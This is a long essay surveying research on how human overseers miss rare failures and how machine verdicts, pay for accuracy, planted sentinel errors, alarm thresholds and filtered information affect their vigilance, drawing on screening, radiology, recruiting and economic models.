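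A stricter criterion for reporting a target makes sense when targets are rare. Suppose that people in the 2005 experiment made both kinds of mistake equally often when half of the displays contained a tool. If only 1 percent did, someone with the same eyesight who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would miss 53 percent of the tools. Someone who considered a miss about six times as bad as a false alarm would do best to miss 30 percent. If a miss were 99 times as bad, which is surely closer to the truth for a bomb in a suitcase, they should miss only 7 percent, the same as when half of the displays contained a tool.

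People can pay less attention even when their measured sensitivity barely changes. The overseer in the one-process example missed far more failures when they happened once in 1,000 times than when they happened once in 100. Signal detection theory would describe this almost entirely as a stricter criterion, because d′, the standard measure of sensitivity, falls only from about 2.8 to 2.6. Yet the overseer is absorbing far less information.

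People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe's group at first suspected that this haste explained the misses, but making people slow down did not eliminate them. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, then raised prevalence to 98 percent. If people simply hurried their most frequent answer, they should have rushed to say "yes". Instead they took much longer to say "no" and raised more false alarms. Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that prevalence changes both how much evidence people need to call an item a target and how long they search before giving up. Both are choices in the theory's sense, since the first balances misses against false alarms and the second misses against time.

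Failures to recognise a target are harder to describe as a choice. In *Failures of Perception in the Low-Prevalence Effect* (2015), Hout, Walenchok and colleagues tracked people's eyes and found that people often looked directly at rare targets without reporting them. People still missed rare targets more often than common ones when pictures appeared one after another in the same place, so that they could not cut the search short. A rational inattention theorist could reply that being ready to recognise something also takes attention, and that people withhold it from things they rarely see. This is close to Woodford's idea that having the capacity to notice something uses up attention. The reply is difficult to test because it can explain nearly any miss.

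Some misses are slips. After pressing "no" dozens of times, people may press it again before they can stop themselves. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. In later experiments with harder, more realistic images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves, so slips are only part of the explanation.

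A better way to test whether people choose their misses is to change how much a miss costs them. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied how often targets appeared and how much participants earned for finding them or lost for missing them. Detection fell as targets became rarer, but a large enough reward for finding them restored it. A model that assumes people maximise their reward predicted the detection rates well. So, at least in that task, people could find rare targets and missed them because that earned them more.

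Other trials suggest that people don't work out the best criterion from what they know about the odds. In the 2007 experiments, several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed, but short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback succeeded. The improvement lasted into the following period, when targets were rare again and participants got no feedback. The newly trained screeners also did better at low prevalence after such a burst than before it, although everyone did the blocks in the same order, so practice may have helped. People couldn't learn from a burst how rare targets would be afterwards, so someone who calculated the best criterion from the true odds would have gone back to missing targets once they were rare again.

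Schwark and colleagues reached a similar result in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012). They falsely told some participants that they had missed targets. Those participants then found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms.

These results fit a person who responds sensibly to stakes but estimates the probability of failure from recent experience. Rational inattention can accommodate this by treating the estimate as a mistaken belief. The mistake matters a lot in practice, because an overseer whose criterion depends on recent experience will become more likely to miss failures during every quiet period, even if they know the official failure rate and care a great deal about catching failures.

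### The long watch

Testing people on rare targets takes a long time. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a participant has to examine 2,000 displays to see 20 targets, and may be tired or bored well before the end. The basic model does not account for fatigue or boredom, because it keeps λ constant throughout a shift.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began the study of long watches during the Second World War, after the Royal Air Force became concerned that its radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described a two-hour test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, once a second. Occasionally it took a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. Performance declined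 only slightly after that.

The simplest way to add fatigue to the model is to let λ rise during the shift. A small rise could cause many more missed failures. In the earlier example of an overseer with 1,000 processes, an 18 percent rise nearly doubled the share missed. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews lend some support to the idea that a long watch takes effort, arguing in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that people find these apparently undemanding tasks tiring and unpleasant.

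Learning could produce the same decline without fatigue. People may begin the watch expecting more signals than they get, learn how rare signals are, and then demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Mackworth found that the decline largely disappeared when he told people after each signal whether they had caught it. This counts against simple exhaustion, since feedback doesn't give anyone a rest. The feedback may instead have shown people that signals were still coming, or given them a reason to care. If λ rises with time, the overseer needs a break, but if expectations have fallen, they will still be low after the break.

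### Students, players and professionals

Most participants in these experiments were students or volunteers, and the phone game's players were playing for fun, so they had little to lose from a miss. Their results are best used as evidence for the direction of an effect, and studies of professionals have mostly found the same direction. Airport recruits and practising radiologists both missed more targets when targets were rare, even though radiologists know how serious a missed cancer is.

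The size of an effect is less likely to carry over. Professionals face larger stakes, which should make them more careful, but they have also seen nothing go wrong for years, while a student in an experiment with 1 percent prevalence has had only an afternoon to learn that targets are rare. Skill may matter too. In the tennis data, the shift towards calling close balls in seems larger in the early rounds than from the quarterfinals onwards, when tournaments can be more selective about officials. That difference may be due to chance, and the stakes were also higher in the later matches.

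No laboratory has studied failures as rare as those many overseers are employed to catch. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 cases, an experimenter would need 2 million cases to observe it 20 times. An organisation measuring how often its own staff miss such a fault usually has to insert test cases, which makes staff encounter the fault more often than they normally would.

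## Why does a more reliable machine get less scrutiny, and can incentives restore it?

A machine often examines a process before the overseer does. A scanner marks a bag as suspicious, or a program reports that a batch of records is clean, and the overseer then decides how closely to look.

### A verdict that arrives before the person looks

*Human and Machine*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, adds such a machine to the theory of rational inattention. The person learns the machine's verdict without effort and then chooses how much more to find out, losing λ in utility per unit of mutual information. In the basic version, an all-clear is always right, while an alarm only raises the probability of a failure. A correct decision gives a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, so a miss is as bad as a false alarm.

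Suppose λ is such that a person who looks decides correctly 90 percent of the time. That person looks only if the chance of failure is between 10 and 90 percent. The table applies the model's formulas to three machines. Each cell gives the figure without the machine, then with it.

| Chance of failure, before and after an alarm | Misses per 100 cases | False alarms per 100 cases | Attention per case, in bits |
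|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, rising to 50% | 5.0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.05 |
| 30%, rising to 50% | 7.5 → 3.0 | 2.5 → 3.0 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| 15%, rising to 95% | 9.4 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.14 → 0 |

The total number of errors falls in every row, and Boyacı and colleagues prove that in this model a machine never makes decisions less accurate. But the machine can increase false alarms, as it does in all three rows, because its alarms make the person more willing to step in and some of the cases it flags are sound.

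The machine can raise or lower the person's mental effort. In the first row, effort rises: the person used to ignore every case because failures were too rare, and the machine now picks out a few worth checking. In the third row, effort falls because an alarm is so convincing that the person acts on it without looking. In the basic model, effort can rise only if the initial probability of failure was below 50%.

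An overseer can rarely rely on a machine's all-clear being right. In the earlier one-process example, the probability of failure was 1 in 100, a failure lost $100, intervening cost $1 and attention cost $20 per nat. The same overseer now has a machine that flags most failures and 0.5 percent of working processes.

| Machine | Attention spent per process | Failures missed | Working processes stopped |
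|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 cents | 2.8% | 19% |
| Flags 90% of failures | 4 cents | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Flags 97% of failures | none | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The overseer is much better off with either machine, but nearly all of the gain comes from less effort and fewer false alarms. The share of failures that get through hardly changes. The overseer still leaves a process running once its chance of failure is down to the threshold of 1 in 2,875. The first machine lowers the chance most of the way to the threshold, and the overseer's own checks lower it the rest of the way. The second machine lowers it below the threshold by itself, so the overseer stops checking the processes that machine clears and misses any failures among them.

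### When good advice ends the search

Chen, Lin and Huang's *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) extends the accuracy result. If a case can be in only two states, such as failing or working, advice never lowers the expected payoff of the final decision, but with three states it can. The two-state result holds for any payoffs and for a broad class of attention costs that includes mutual information.

In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment has a value of 3 for patients with a severe condition (10 percent), 1 for those with a mild condition (30 percent), and -3 for the remaining 60 percent, whom it harms. Without advice, the doctor investigates, and the decisions have an average value of 0.364 per patient. Then a machine identifies every severe case perfectly, and the doctor treats those patients at once. Among the other patients, one in three would benefit slightly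 from treatment and two in three would be harmed, and it is no longer worth the effort to tell them apart. The doctor therefore treats none of them, and the average value falls to 0.300, a loss of 17.6 percent.

The doctor has still gained, because the earlier investigations took effort worth 0.244 per patient. A hospital that measures only outcomes would miss this gain and find that treatment got worse with a perfect detector.

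In a second example, someone sorts cases into three serious categories and a routine one. Without advice, they concentrate on telling the serious categories apart. When a hint says that a case is probably routine, they shift attention to recognising routine cases and become worse at sorting the serious ones. The total loss is only 0.6 percent, and Chen and colleagues chose the numbers in both examples to produce a loss. But most real processes can fail in several ways, so the first example describes a plausible danger. If a tool catches the worst kind of failure, people may stop doing a search that also used to find the other kinds.

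### Recruiters with a better tool

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people relax when their tool improves. He had 181 professional recruiters judge 44 job applicants on their mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the résumés. Some recruiters had an AI tool that was right 85 percent of the time, some had one that was right 75 percent of the time, and some had none. Those with the better tool spent less time and effort on each résumé and were more inclined to follow the tool's recommendations.

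The effect on the quality of the recruiters' decisions is less clear. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time with no tool, 75.4 percent with the worse tool and 74.4 percent with the better one. On a measure that accounted for confidence, those with the worse tool did better, but the difference barely reached statistical significance. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two tools differed in several phrases as well as in the percentage (for instance, one had performed "very well" and the other "well"), so it is hard to know what the recruiters were responding to. He is more confident in the results on time and effort.

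Blindly following the better tool would have been right 85 percent of the time, so a rationally inattentive recruiter would have done at least that well. The real recruiters put in less effort, as the theory predicts, but overruled the tool often enough to lower their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people reduced their effort when the AI was confident but gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was.

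Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That conclusion follows if all mistakes matter equally and the tool makes fewer of them. It may not hold for an overseer whose job is to catch the one error in 1,000 that does serious harm.

### Why pay for accuracy stops working

The overseers in these models bear the losses from their own mistakes, but most real overseers are employees, and their employer has to give them a reason to check. If the machine is nearly always right, a reviewer whose pay depends on accuracy earns almost as much by approving everything as by checking. The employer therefore has to pay more to make checking worthwhile as errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025.

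Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version. In their simplest specification, a reviewer who makes an effort e catches that share of the machine's errors, and the effort is as unpleasant as losing e²/2. Measured in dollars, catching half the errors takes 12.5 cents of effort per case. If the employer pays R for each correct case and the machine errs with probability p, the reviewer chooses e to maximise

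R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2

The reviewer's best choice is e = Rp. For the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the employer must set R at 0.5/p, which is $5 per case if the machine errs once in 10 cases, $50 if it errs once in 100 and $500 if it errs once in 1,000. The employer pays nearly all of that money for cases the machine got right.

The checking may be well worth having, even though no employer would pay $500 for it. If an uncaught error costs the employer $1,000 and the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, catching half of the errors saves 50 cents a case and takes 12.5 cents of effort.

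Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is linear in accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Paying only for a random sample of checked cases doesn't help, because if the employer checks one case in ten, the reward for each must be ten times as large. Fines could help, since a reviewer who owed $500 for each missed error would check for a much smaller wage. But the model excludes negative pay, and few employees could afford such fines, so limited liability is again the problem.

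Yin and colleagues then allow pay to depend in any way on the record of correct and incorrect cases, as long as more correct answers never reduce it. They find a weaker bound, in which a risk-neutral reviewer's expected pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the machine's error rate. When errors fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000, this bound doubles, while 1/p increases 100-fold. The bound still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

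In the proof, effort affects pay only by raising overall accuracy, x = 1 − p(1 − e), and when p is small, even a lot of effort raises x very little. Expected pay must therefore climb steeply as x approaches 1, with a slope of at least some constant divided by 1 − x. Integrating this bound gives the logarithm.

This argument requires a single pay rule to work for every value of p. An employer who knows p and can pay by the batch can pay less. Suppose the machine errs once in 1,000 times and the employer pays $824 for each batch of 1,000 cases without a single mistake. The reviewer then does best to catch half of the errors, earns the bonus about 61 percent of the time, and receives an average of 50 cents per case instead of $500. But to know that a batch contains no mistakes, someone has to check all 1,000 cases properly, which is the job the employer is paying the reviewer to do. The batch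 must also grow as errors become rarer, and a reviewer who dislikes risk would demand more money.

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon's analysis implies that a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI system, use it without human checks and accept the failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The Initiative also suggests systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where they are likely to find errors.

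### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks as a remedy. The employer gives the machine's output a known error in a random share ρ of cases, called the audit rate, and pays a bonus b whenever the reviewer corrects one. The reviewer doesn't know which cases these are and so must choose one level of effort for all of them. With u(b) for the utility of the bonus, the reviewer maximises

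ρ × e × u(b) − e²/2

and the solution is

e = ρ × u(b)

The reviewer's choice of e does not depend on the machine's error rate, p. If one case in 20 is a sentinel and the bonus for catching one is $10, a risk-neutral reviewer sets e at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and catches half of the errors. Bonuses then average 25 cents per case, whether the machine errs once in 10 cases or once in a million.

Risk aversion makes this more expensive. If the utility of a bonus is its square root, the bonus has to be $100 to produce the same effort, and the average payment rises to $2.50. Doubling the audit rate cuts the required bonus to $25 and the average payment to $1.25, so frequent small bonuses work better with a risk-averse reviewer. But they require more sentinels, which the employer has to make and which take up the reviewer's time without producing useful work.

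Sentinels can also lead an overseer to check processes that aren't worth checking. In the one-process example, the overseer doesn't look at a process that fails once in 5,000 times. Suppose the employer plants a failure in one process in 100 and pays $100 for catching it. The overseer now misses only about 3 percent of real failures, but also stops 19 percent of the working processes. Effort and interventions together cost about 50 cents per process and prevent only about 2 cents of real losses. If a failure would instead do $10,000 of damage to the company, and the overseer would bear only $100 of it, the same scheme would prevent nearly $2 of damage per process for the same 50 cents. Sentinels are therefore most worthwhile where the overseer has much less to lose from a failure than everyone else does.

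Yin and colleagues leave false alarms out of their basic model. They assume that a reviewer who checks a correct output never spoils it, so the employer needs to pay a bonus only for errors caught. In practice, a reviewer could collect that bonus by flagging everything, so the employer would also have to penalize false alarms.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data, with simulated reviewers who responded to pay as the model assumes. For the same precision in the final estimates, it cost about 80 percent less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70 percent less on the protein data. It still did better when the simulated reviewers responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the employer expected. These results assume that people behave roughly as the model describes, and only an experiment with real reviewers could establish whether they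 do.

### False threats in real luggage

Airport security has planted errors for many years through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets a message after catching or missing the added image, and the software records the result. Screeners get this immediate feedback instead of the bonus that reviewers get in Yin and colleagues' model.

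These records measure how many of the inserted images each screener catches. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger concluded that they are good enough to judge individual screeners only if managers pool a large amount of data and use a large, representative library of threats. Some images are much harder than others because of the angle of the object, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is, so a screener who happens to get hard ones could look careless. By chance alone, someone who catches 80 percent of threats in the long run will often score anywhere from 70 to 90 percent on 20 images, and it takes about 400 images to narrow that range to 78 to 82 percent.

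Real bombs are too rare for the records to show how many a screener would catch. The best reason to think that inserted images help is indirect. In the baggage experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people better at finding rare ones. Inserted images do something similar throughout the shift, though less intensively.

### Errors that nobody planted

Reviewers may learn to recognise sentinels. Yin and colleagues show that a reviewer's effort on an ordinary-looking case then depends on how likely it seems to be a sentinel, and this probability replaces ρ in the formula. Suppose one case in 20 is a sentinel with a $10 bonus, and the reviewer can spot four out of five sentinels at a glance. Only about one in 100 of the remaining cases is a sentinel, so effort on them falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The reviewer catches all of the obvious sentinels and a tenth of the others, for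 an overall score of 82 percent. The employer would conclude from this score that the reviewer is excellent, even though the reviewer catches only 10 percent of the machine's real errors.

The best protection Yin and colleagues propose is to reuse real errors that the machine made and somebody corrected. Such a case has nothing unusual about it except the error, so the reviewer can recognize it as a sentinel only by checking the output. If the employer alters outputs instead, the size of the change matters. When a planted error in a measurement is too small, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept it, and when it is too large, even a careless reviewer can notice it. Yin and colleagues argue that a fairly easy sentinel can still be useful in work such as proofreading, where most of the effort goes into reading the text rather than correcting it.

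But a file of past errors contains only the ones somebody noticed, just as the accounting records left out every variance within the tolerance. If the machine also makes a kind of mistake that reviewers have always overlooked, no sentinel drawn from the file will contain it, and reviewers who learn from the bonuses where errors are found will look there even less. Altered outputs, too, contain only errors that their designers thought of. If an employer plants wrong totals in invoices, reviewers will check the arithmetic but may never check whether the supplier exists.

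### Workers who can't check equally well

The same bonus for catching errors will lead some workers to check more than others. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI tool and check the result, or hand it over without checking. A worker who detects an error redoes the task. Workers differ in how well they detect errors and in how much effort the task takes them.

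In the paper's main numerical example, workers succeed 75 percent of the time on their own and the tool succeeds 65 percent of the time. A success is worth 14 more to the worker than a failure, and for some workers, doing the task takes effort worth 1. Such a worker does the task themselves if they would catch slightly less than 41 percent of the tool's errors when checking at full effort. If they would catch slightly more, they hand over every task and check hard enough to catch about 35 percent of the errors. Checking jumps from nothing to a substantial amount between two almost identical workers, whose success rates differ by only about one percentage point.

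The jump occurs because the benefit of delegating work is proportional to the amount delegated, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

Someone who finds the task harder, with an effort worth 2, always delegates. They check nothing if they would catch less than about 25 percent of errors at full effort, and their success rate falls from 75 percent to 65 percent. As their ability rises above that level, their checking increases gradually from zero.

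The jump is most harmful among people who are poor at checking. Take two workers who would each catch only a sixth of the errors at full effort. Suppose the task takes effort worth slightly less than 1.4 for the first and slightly more than 1.4 for the second. The first does it alone and succeeds 75 percent of the time. The second hands it over, checks nothing and succeeds 65 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues stress that neither is lazy or biased, since both weigh their own effort against their own reward.

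An employer could offer the second worker a bonus for catching the tool's errors. But only people who delegate can earn that bonus, so it would also give the first worker a reason to stop doing the task alone.

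## When does showing the overseer less make oversight better?

Bonuses and planted errors change what an overseer gains by checking. An employer can also reduce what the overseer has to check, usually by installing an alarm and letting the overseer ignore whatever doesn't set it off.

### What an alert does to the overseer's beliefs

Suppose we add an alarm to the earlier process, which fails one time in 1,000. A failure loses $100, an intervention costs $1 and attention costs $20 per nat. The alarm sounds for 95 percent of failing processes and 5 percent of working ones.

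Out of a million processes, 1,000 are failing, and the alarm sounds for 950 of them. It also sounds for 49,950 of the 999,000 that are working, so only about 1 alert in 54 flags an actual failure. Of the 949,100 processes that raise no alert, 50 are failing, or about 1 in 19,000.

The overseer examines a flagged process because it falls between the inattention threshold, p* (1 in 2,875), and the point at which the overseer would step in without looking (about 1 in 20). An unflagged process is now far below p*, so the overseer stops looking at it.

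| | Failures missed | Working processes stopped | Attention per process | Total cost per process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 34% | 1.3% | 4.4 cents | 9.2 cents |
| Alarm | 6% | 1.8% | 1.8 cents | 4.3 cents |

The alarm greatly improves oversight, and the overseer catches nearly 99 percent of the flagged failures. But 50 of the 61 failures per million that still get through are among processes that nobody looks at.

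The danger is clearer with a weaker alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds for only 70 percent of failures and, as before, for 5 percent of working processes. When it is silent, the chance of failure still falls to just below p*, so the overseer again ignores every unflagged process and misses 31 percent of failures, only slightly fewer than with no alarm. A buyer who expected the overseer to keep catching two-thirds of the failures the alarm missed would have predicted that only about 10 percent of all failures would be missed.

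People can also infer too much when a system withholds its output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, described in written cases. The condition can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three, and an AI model rated how likely each cause was. For about half of the clinicians, the system hid the ratings that would have misled them, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. The table covers only the decisions where the system hid a rating or would have hidden it.

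| | Correct decisions | Treated without needing it | Left untreated despite needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading rating shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Rating hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad ratings eliminated the extra false alarms but none of the extra misses. The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm they understood that a withheld rating could have been for or against the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing rating to mean the condition was absent, or that the causes still displayed came to mind more easily. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so haste or tiredness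 could explain some of the increase in misses.

### An alarm tuned for itself

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an alarm and the person who responds to it as a single detector. In their model, both receive noisy evidence about the same process and some of the noise is shared, so the person's judgment adds less information than an independent one would. Designers usually chose the threshold that best balanced detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not maximise the joint performance of the alarm and the person, which depends heavily on how well the threshold suits the person's way of monitoring.

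A simplified version of the running example shows why. Suppose the alarm sounds when a normally distributed reading, which tends to be higher in failing processes, exceeds a level that engineers can adjust. Suppose also that the overseer checks every alert, always gets the right answer, and pays a fixed amount per check. The last three columns give the average loss per process in cents.

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Working processes flagged | Alarm stops processes by itself | Overseer's check costs 10 cents | Overseer's check costs 50 cents |
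|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83% | 0.9% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 88% | 1.6% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

Each threshold is the best one for a different column. If the alarm works alone, every false alarm causes a needless $1 stoppage, so it should sound only when the evidence is fairly strong. With an overseer who can dismiss a false alarm for 10 cents, it should sound much more readily. If the same overseer becomes so busy that a check costs 50 cents, the threshold should go most of the way back up. An engineer can't find the right setting by testing the alarm on its own, without knowing who will answer it and what else they have to do. Sorkin and Woods conclude that designers could make large gains by adjusting alarms to the operator's workload. The example favors the low threshold because it assumes that people keep answering alerts that are nearly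 always false, and experience in hospitals and control rooms suggests that they don't.

An alarm can also show how strong the evidence is. Suppose it gives a strong alert above the high threshold in the table and a weak alert between the low and high thresholds. About 1 in 12 strong alerts is real, which is enough for the original overseer, who pays $20 per nat, to stop the process without looking. About 1 in 330 weak alerts is real, which justifies a brief look. The overseer still misses about 6 percent of failures, but stops 1.2 percent of working processes instead of 1.8 percent, and the total cost falls from 4.3 to 2.4 cents per process.

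Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such graded alarms in 1988, calling them likelihood alarm displays. Participants performed a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a signal or from noise. The graded alarms could improve how participants divided their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their load.

Colcombe got a less encouraging result in four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby air traffic. Alarms with more false alerts made people worse at tracking and at a simultaneous memory task, and using three levels of alert instead of two did not make up for this. The two results may be compatible, because an alert's level helps someone decide how to respond, but they learn the level only after the alert has interrupted them. Colcombe found that audible alerts in particular quickly pulled attention away from the other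 task. If interruption is most of the problem, a weak alert should probably appear silently on a screen.

### Withholding information on purpose

The overseer in these examples could still look at an unflagged process, but an employer might remove some information altogether. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) ask in *Attention Management* when this would improve decisions. In their model, a well-meaning sender wants the receiver to decide as well as possible but doesn't count the effort the receiver spends on the information. The receiver also cares about that effort and can ignore any part of what the sender provides.

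If there are only two possible states, such as failing and working, the sender should always provide all the information. Information can then only help the receiver tell those two states apart, so withholding some of it cannot direct the receiver's attention to anything more useful. With three or more states, the receiver has to choose which distinctions to learn as well as how much to learn, and may neglect one the sender cares about. In some of these cases, the sender does better by withholding some information.

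Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei's *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) works out what to withhold in an example with three states. Their example is a student whose exam answers can be true, false or uncertain, but it works equally well with a storage tank whose level is too low (−1), normal (0) or too high (1). The overseer chooses a correction a from −1 to 1 and loses the square of its distance from the true state. The attention cost is λ times the average squared distance between the overseer's beliefs before and after learning, where a belief is a list of three probabilities. Lipnowski and colleagues chose this measure, which differs from mutual information, mainly because it makes the problem solvable.

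Suppose two messages would lead the overseer to beliefs v and v′ and corrections a and a′. An overseer who ignores the difference between the messages makes worse corrections but saves attention. The loss is proportional to (a − a′)² and the saving to λ times the squared distance between the beliefs, with the same multiplier in both. The overseer therefore pays attention to the difference only if

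(a − a′)² ≥ λ × ‖v − v′‖²

If the messages reveal the state, each message makes the overseer certain, and the squared distance between any two of the resulting beliefs is 2. Telling a low tank from a high one changes the correction by 2, so it is worthwhile if 4 ≥ 2λ, or λ ≤ 2. Telling a low tank from a normal one changes the correction by only 1, so it is worthwhile only if 1 ≥ 2λ, or λ ≤ 1/2. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that only messages with neighboring corrections need to be compared, so an overseer who is shown everything is fully attentive only if λ ≤ 1/2.

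If the three levels are equally likely, an overseer who is shown everything learns only a direction once λ passes 1/2. They are either two-thirds sure that the tank is low and one-third that it is normal, or two-thirds sure that it is high and one-third that it is normal, and they correct by two-thirds in that direction. They never mistake a low tank for a high one, but they adjust every normal tank unnecessarily.

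| Price of attention λ | Best policy for the sender | Average loss if everything is shown | Average loss under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Show everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Report about 1 in 15 low and high tanks as normal | 0.222 | 0.045 |
| 1 | Report every normal tank as low | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| Above 2 | None helps | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At λ = 0.6, a few false reports of "normal" cut the loss by four-fifths. The false reports make that message less certain, which brings the belief it produces closer to the other two messages' beliefs. The squared distance falls from 2 to 1.67, and 0.6 × 1.67 is 1, so the overseer is now just willing to tell all three messages apart. Learning the direction alone is now less accurate, because some of the information the overseer would have used is gone.

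Lipnowski and colleagues call the policy at 0.6 downplaying and the policy at 1 exaggerating. With equal odds, the best policy switches abruptly between them when λ is about 0.86. Downplaying causes rarer but larger mistakes than exaggerating. An employer who feared an overflow would hesitate to report full tanks as normal, regardless of the average loss, and squared error may be a poor measure of the harm an overflow does.

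The overseer does not benefit from either policy. If the sender showed everything, the overseer could ignore the same details and reach the same result with the same effort, so hiding details can't make them better off by their own standards. The filter makes them work harder than they want to, which suits an employer who cares about the decisions but not about the overseer's effort.

### When the message itself takes effort

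In the tank example, the overseer's effort depends on how much they learn about the tank. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, assume instead that the effort goes into understanding the sender's message. They measure it by the mutual information between the message and what the receiver takes in. An earlier presentation, Bloedel and Segal's *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (2019), splits this into two parts:

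information absorbed from the message = information about the state + information about noise in the message

Under this assumption, random misreporting like that used on the tanks would add noise that takes effort to follow. Lipnowski and colleagues think their own attention cost better suits processing available data, and Bloedel and Segal's better suits deciphering direct communication. An overseer reading a log is closer to the first case, and one reading a colleague's handover note is closer to the second.

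In Bloedel and Segal's model, a receiver decides whether to act, and the state is the gain or loss from acting. A sender who shares the receiver's aims should merge the cases with intermediate and high stakes, and give full details of those with low stakes. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that the sender makes a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the receiver find out which action is right.

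Hiding how much is at stake can reduce an overseer's losses from mistakes, even when the stakes are high. Suppose that stepping in would gain or lose either $50 or $120, with all four outcomes equally likely, and that λ is $20 per nat. An overseer who can see the amounts gets 7.6 percent of the $50 cases wrong but only 0.25 percent of the $120 cases, and these mistakes lose an average of $2.05 a case. If the messages show only whether stepping in would gain or lose money, the overseer treats every case as worth the average, $85, and gets 1.4 percent of all cases wrong. The average loss falls to $1.20, while the overseer's effort rises from the equivalent of $11.00 a case to $12.40.

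Merging trivial cases with serious ones makes oversight worse. If half the cases were worth $5 and half $85, hiding which were which from the overseer would raise the average loss from $1.69 to $4.29, because the serious cases would get less care. For example, an overseer who gets identical alerts for a jammed printer and an overheating reactor will spend attention on the printer that the reactor should get.

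Bloedel and Segal also show that the case for withholding information disappears if the receiver has a fixed attention capacity and the same aims as the sender. Withholding works by making people attend more closely, but this receiver uses all of their capacity whatever they are shown. The sender should therefore show them everything and let them choose what to attend to. This weakens the argument for filtering what overloaded overseers see, even though they seem to need filters most. But the result assumes that ignoring information takes no effort. An overseer who has to search a cluttered screen may still benefit from a tidier one, for reasons outside these models.

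The sender also has to stick to a rule for what to report. In Bloedel and Segal's model, a sender who decides case by case is tempted to exaggerate, even when it wants what is best for the receiver. The receiver knows this and discounts the message, so the sender can credibly convey only whether to act. An engineering team that marks each of its own alerts "urgent" by hand would have the same problem, which is a reason to publish the criteria for each grade and stick to them.

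### From theorems to screens

Setting the threshold for the alarm and overseer together is the best-supported design choice, since Sorkin and Woods analysed exactly that problem.

Ranking also has some support. A score for each process contains all the information in an alarm based on that score, and more. If a process can only be failing or working, Chen and colleagues' two-state result implies that replacing the alarm with the scores can't make a rationally inattentive overseer's decisions worse on average. This assumes that a list of scores is as easy to take in as an alarm, which also concerns designers who have built such lists. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a method that ranks public health data for human reviewers. It recommends giving reviewers enough context to judge each item without overloading them, and working with them to improve the method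 instead of adjusting thresholds arbitrarily.

The guarantee no longer holds once a process can fail in several ways. Chen and colleagues prove that if some advice would make decisions worse, there is also a way to make advice steadily more informative that first harms decisions and only later improves them. An upgrade that is better by every technical measure can therefore lead to worse decisions if it stops people investigating without being good enough to replace their investigations.

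Bloedel and Segal's result has to be extrapolated further to justify grouping alerts. It supports merging serious cases that call for the same response, when there are only two possible responses and the effort of paying attention is measured by mutual information. It doesn't cover an overseer who gets one alert for 50 pumps and has to work out which of them to shut down.

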